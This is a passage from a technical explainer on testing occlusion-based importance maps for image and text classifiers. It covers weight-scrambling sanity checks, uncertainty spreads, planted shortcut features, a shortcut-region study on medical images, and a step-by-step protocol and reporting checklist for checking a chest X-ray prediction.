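But an occlusion map can keep part of its shape for a reason unrelated to what the network has learned. Suppose two of an image's four patches are completely black and the mask is black too. Those patches score 0 whatever the weights are. If the other two score 0.6 and 0.3 before the weights are scrambled and 0.01 and −0.02 afterwards, the rank correlation between the absolute scores is 0.78, even though those two patches have swapped ranks. Leaving out patches that the mask doesn't change removes this false agreement. Comparing the raw scores is also important,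 because rescaling each map to full colour makes 0.02 look as important as 0.6.

### Sanity checks for explanation uncertainty

In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye extend both checks to maps with error bars. They argue that importance scores should vary more across dropout passes or ensemble members when a network loses information. The spread should therefore grow as they scramble more layers, starting from the input, and be larger for a network trained on shuffled labels than for one trained on real labels.

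They tested dropout on CIFAR-10, and dropout, ensembles, DropConnect and Flipout on California house prices. DropConnect switches off random weights instead of units, and Flipout samples the weights from fitted Gaussians. The table shows which combinations they counted as passing.

| Data | Uncertainty method | Explanation method | Scrambled weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | Guided backpropagation | Pass | Pass |
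| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | Integrated gradients | Pass | Pass |
| House prices | Dropout | Guided backpropagation | Pass | Fail |
| House prices | Dropout | LIME | Fail | Pass |
| House prices | DropConnect | Guided backpropagation | Fail | Fail |
| House prices | DropConnect | LIME | Fail | Fail |
| House prices | Flipout | Guided backpropagation | Fail | Fail |
| House prices | Flipout | LIME | Fail | Pass |
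| House prices | Ensemble | Guided backpropagation | Pass | Pass |
| House prices | Ensemble | LIME | Pass | Pass |

Only ensembles passed every test on house prices, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that dropout always passed too. The comparison may favour ensembles, because the other methods added randomness only to the last layer, while the members of an ensemble differ in every layer.

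The passes on CIFAR-10 are less convincing, because there the researchers measured how similar the maps were before and after. On their scale, 1 means identical. Low similarity shows that the spread changed, but not that it increased. With integrated gradients, the spread maps for real and shuffled labels still had a similarity of 0.89. In an example with scrambled weights, the mean and spread maps both became almost blank, which suggests that the spread shrank.

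A shrinking spread isn't necessarily a fault, either. A scrambled classifier with ten classes might give each class a probability of about 0.1 for any input and dropout mask. All occlusion scores would then be close to 0, with almost no spread, which would accurately describe a network whose output hardly depends on the input. Occlusion could therefore fail Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye's check, though they did not test occlusion.

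### Planting the answer

Researchers can test an importance map by planting a feature in the training data, so that they know in advance what the map should show. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a version of this test for text by Bastings and colleagues, who add a shortcut to the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether an explanation method ranks the shortcut near the top.

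For example, someone could add the meaningless word "zorp" to most of the positive reviews in a training set. If adding "zorp" to negative test reviews turns many of the predictions positive, the classifier uses the word. A faithful map of one of these changed predictions should give "zorp" a high score. Without first checking that the predictions change, a low score would be ambiguous, since the classifier might never have learned to use the word.

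The choice of test reviews also matters. In a glowing review, the other words may be enough for a probability of 0.97 without "zorp", so the occlusion score for "zorp" would be close to 0. That score correctly measures the effect of removing the word, but a test that requires "zorp" to rank first in every review would count it as an error. A planted word is also easier to find than most real shortcuts, because it is in one place and the user can remove it cleanly. Success with "zorp" is therefore weak evidence that the method would find a shortcut spread over a whole image, such as a scanner's colour balance.

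Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, studied more realistic shortcuts in five image datasets. They chose training images so that the label was strongly correlated with something else, without pasting anything into most of the images. In the chest X-rays, 90% of the images with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) came from women and 90% of those without it came from men. The resulting networks were 37 to 41 percentage points less accurate on the worst subgroup than on the best, compared with 10 to 12 points after balanced training. This is good evidence that the networks used a shortcut, but it doesn't show which parts of an X-ray they used to infer a patient's sex.

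Achara and colleagues found these parts by comparing importance maps from three networks: the one being examined, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict sex. Shortcut regions were those where the examined network's ranking agreed with the sex network's ranking more than the balanced network's ranking could explain. They found task regions by swapping the roles of the balanced and sex networks. They then divided each image into 256 squares and masked 32 of them. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the ten combinations of dataset and network, using maps averaged over groups of similar images.

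| Images and network | Shortcut regions masked | Task regions masked | Random regions masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | +1.3 | −26.5 | −8.7 |
| Chest X-rays, vision transformer | +1.1 | −11.3 | −6.5 |
| Lymph-node tissue, ResNet-50 | −4.1 | −6.2 | −5.9 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | −0.3 | −2.5 | −3.6 |

In nine of the ten combinations, masking the task regions lowered accuracy more than random masking did, so these maps had marked content that the networks used. The evidence for the shortcut regions is weaker. Removing a shortcut should narrow the gap between subgroups, but the gap widened in seven of the ten combinations. The maps may have missed the shortcut, the same information may have been visible elsewhere, or the masks may have disturbed the networks in some other way.

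Achara and colleagues call the masking tests informative about whether a mask helps or harms the model, but "not conclusive", partly because masking can make images unlike the training data. Their control shows how large this effect can be. When they repeated the test with squares of 4 pixels instead of 14, random masking lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on lymph-node tissue by 24.2 points, while masking the task regions lowered it by only 6.0. Random masks probably scatter hundreds of tiny squares over the image and create many more edges than masks that follow connected regions. A fairer control would move the original mask to another part of the image without changing its shape.

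They also weakened the shortcut regions and strengthened the task regions inside the networks, without changing any pixels. This narrowed the average gap between subgroups in all ten combinations, by 0.1 to 12.8 points. Weakening random locations instead mostly had no effect or did harm. That supports the maps, but the comparison isn't exact because the random version didn't strengthen anything.

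### A protocol for one prediction

No single test is enough, but a user can check whether a particular conclusion depends on arbitrary settings. Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray a probability of 0.94 for "healthy", and a hospital wants to know whether the tag in the corner contributed. The user could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the question and the main settings before making any map. Here the output is the log-odds of "healthy", the patches are 32 pixels wide and move by 16 pixels, and the replacement value is the average grey of the training images.
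2. Make the map and average its scores over a fixed grid of 49 regions, so that it is comparable with maps made with other patch sizes.
3. Make new maps with one setting changed at a time: the replacement value, the patch size and then the training seed, which means training the network again from another random start.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between each new map and the first one, and note the rank of the region with the tag.
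5. Scramble the weights and make the map once more.
6. Test the conclusion directly by pasting the tag onto scans that the network correctly classified as showing disease. As a control, paste a blank label of the same size in the same place.

The results of steps 3 and 4 might look like this:

| Change | Rank correlation with the first map | Rank of the tag among 49 regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
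| Blur instead of grey | 0.81 | 1 |
| Black instead of grey | 0.55 | 1 |
| 16-pixel patches | 0.74 | 2 |
| 64-pixel patches | 0.70 | 1 |
| Second training seed | 0.48 | 1 |
| Third training seed | 0.52 | 9 |

The tag ranks first or second for every replacement value and patch size, so its importance for this network probably doesn't depend on one particular setting. The rest of the ranking is less reliable. The correlation between the results for grey and black replacement is only 0.55, so the user shouldn't conclude anything from the left lung ranking a few places above the right.

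The network trained from the third seed may really depend less on the tag, so its result doesn't contradict the original network's map. But it is evidence against a general claim that networks trained on these data rely on the tag. Correlations of around 0.5 between seeds would be consistent with the jet-engine results of Nguyen and colleagues. In the shortcut study, networks trained from different seeds also gave different selections of the images most at risk of error, typically with only 26% to 53% in common.

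All the maps in the table together need about 1,170 forward passes, or roughly three seconds at the speed Samek and colleagues reached with VGG-16. Retraining takes far longer. If retraining isn't possible, the conclusion should cover only the network tested.

Step 6 gives the strongest evidence on the hospital's question. If the tag turns many predictions from "disease" to "healthy" and the blank label doesn't, the network uses what is on the tag. If both do, the network may be reacting to any bright rectangle in the corner.

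For the report, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist of ten items. It is a suggestion by two researchers and not an established standard, but it covers most of the choices that can change an occlusion map. For the X-ray, the entries could be short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Network and training data; log-odds of "healthy" |
| Features and display | 32-pixel patches averaged over 49 regions; signed scores, not rescaled |
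| Baseline | Average grey of the training images |
| Meaning of "absent" | One patch replaced, all others visible |
| Path or sampling | All 169 patch positions, no sampling |
| Formal properties | Scores need not add up to the effect of masking everything |
| Approximation and randomness | Dropout off, so repeated maps are identical |
| Sanity check | Rank correlation with the map after scrambling the weights |
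| Faithfulness and stability | Deletion area with blur, compared with random orders; change in the map under slight noise |
| Known failure modes | Redundant regions; edges created by the patch |

The checklist includes random seeds for methods that sample, but has no item for maps of retrained networks, so the user should add those results. The report should also include every map from step 3, because someone who publishes only one of seven maps can choose the one that supports the conclusion they wanted.
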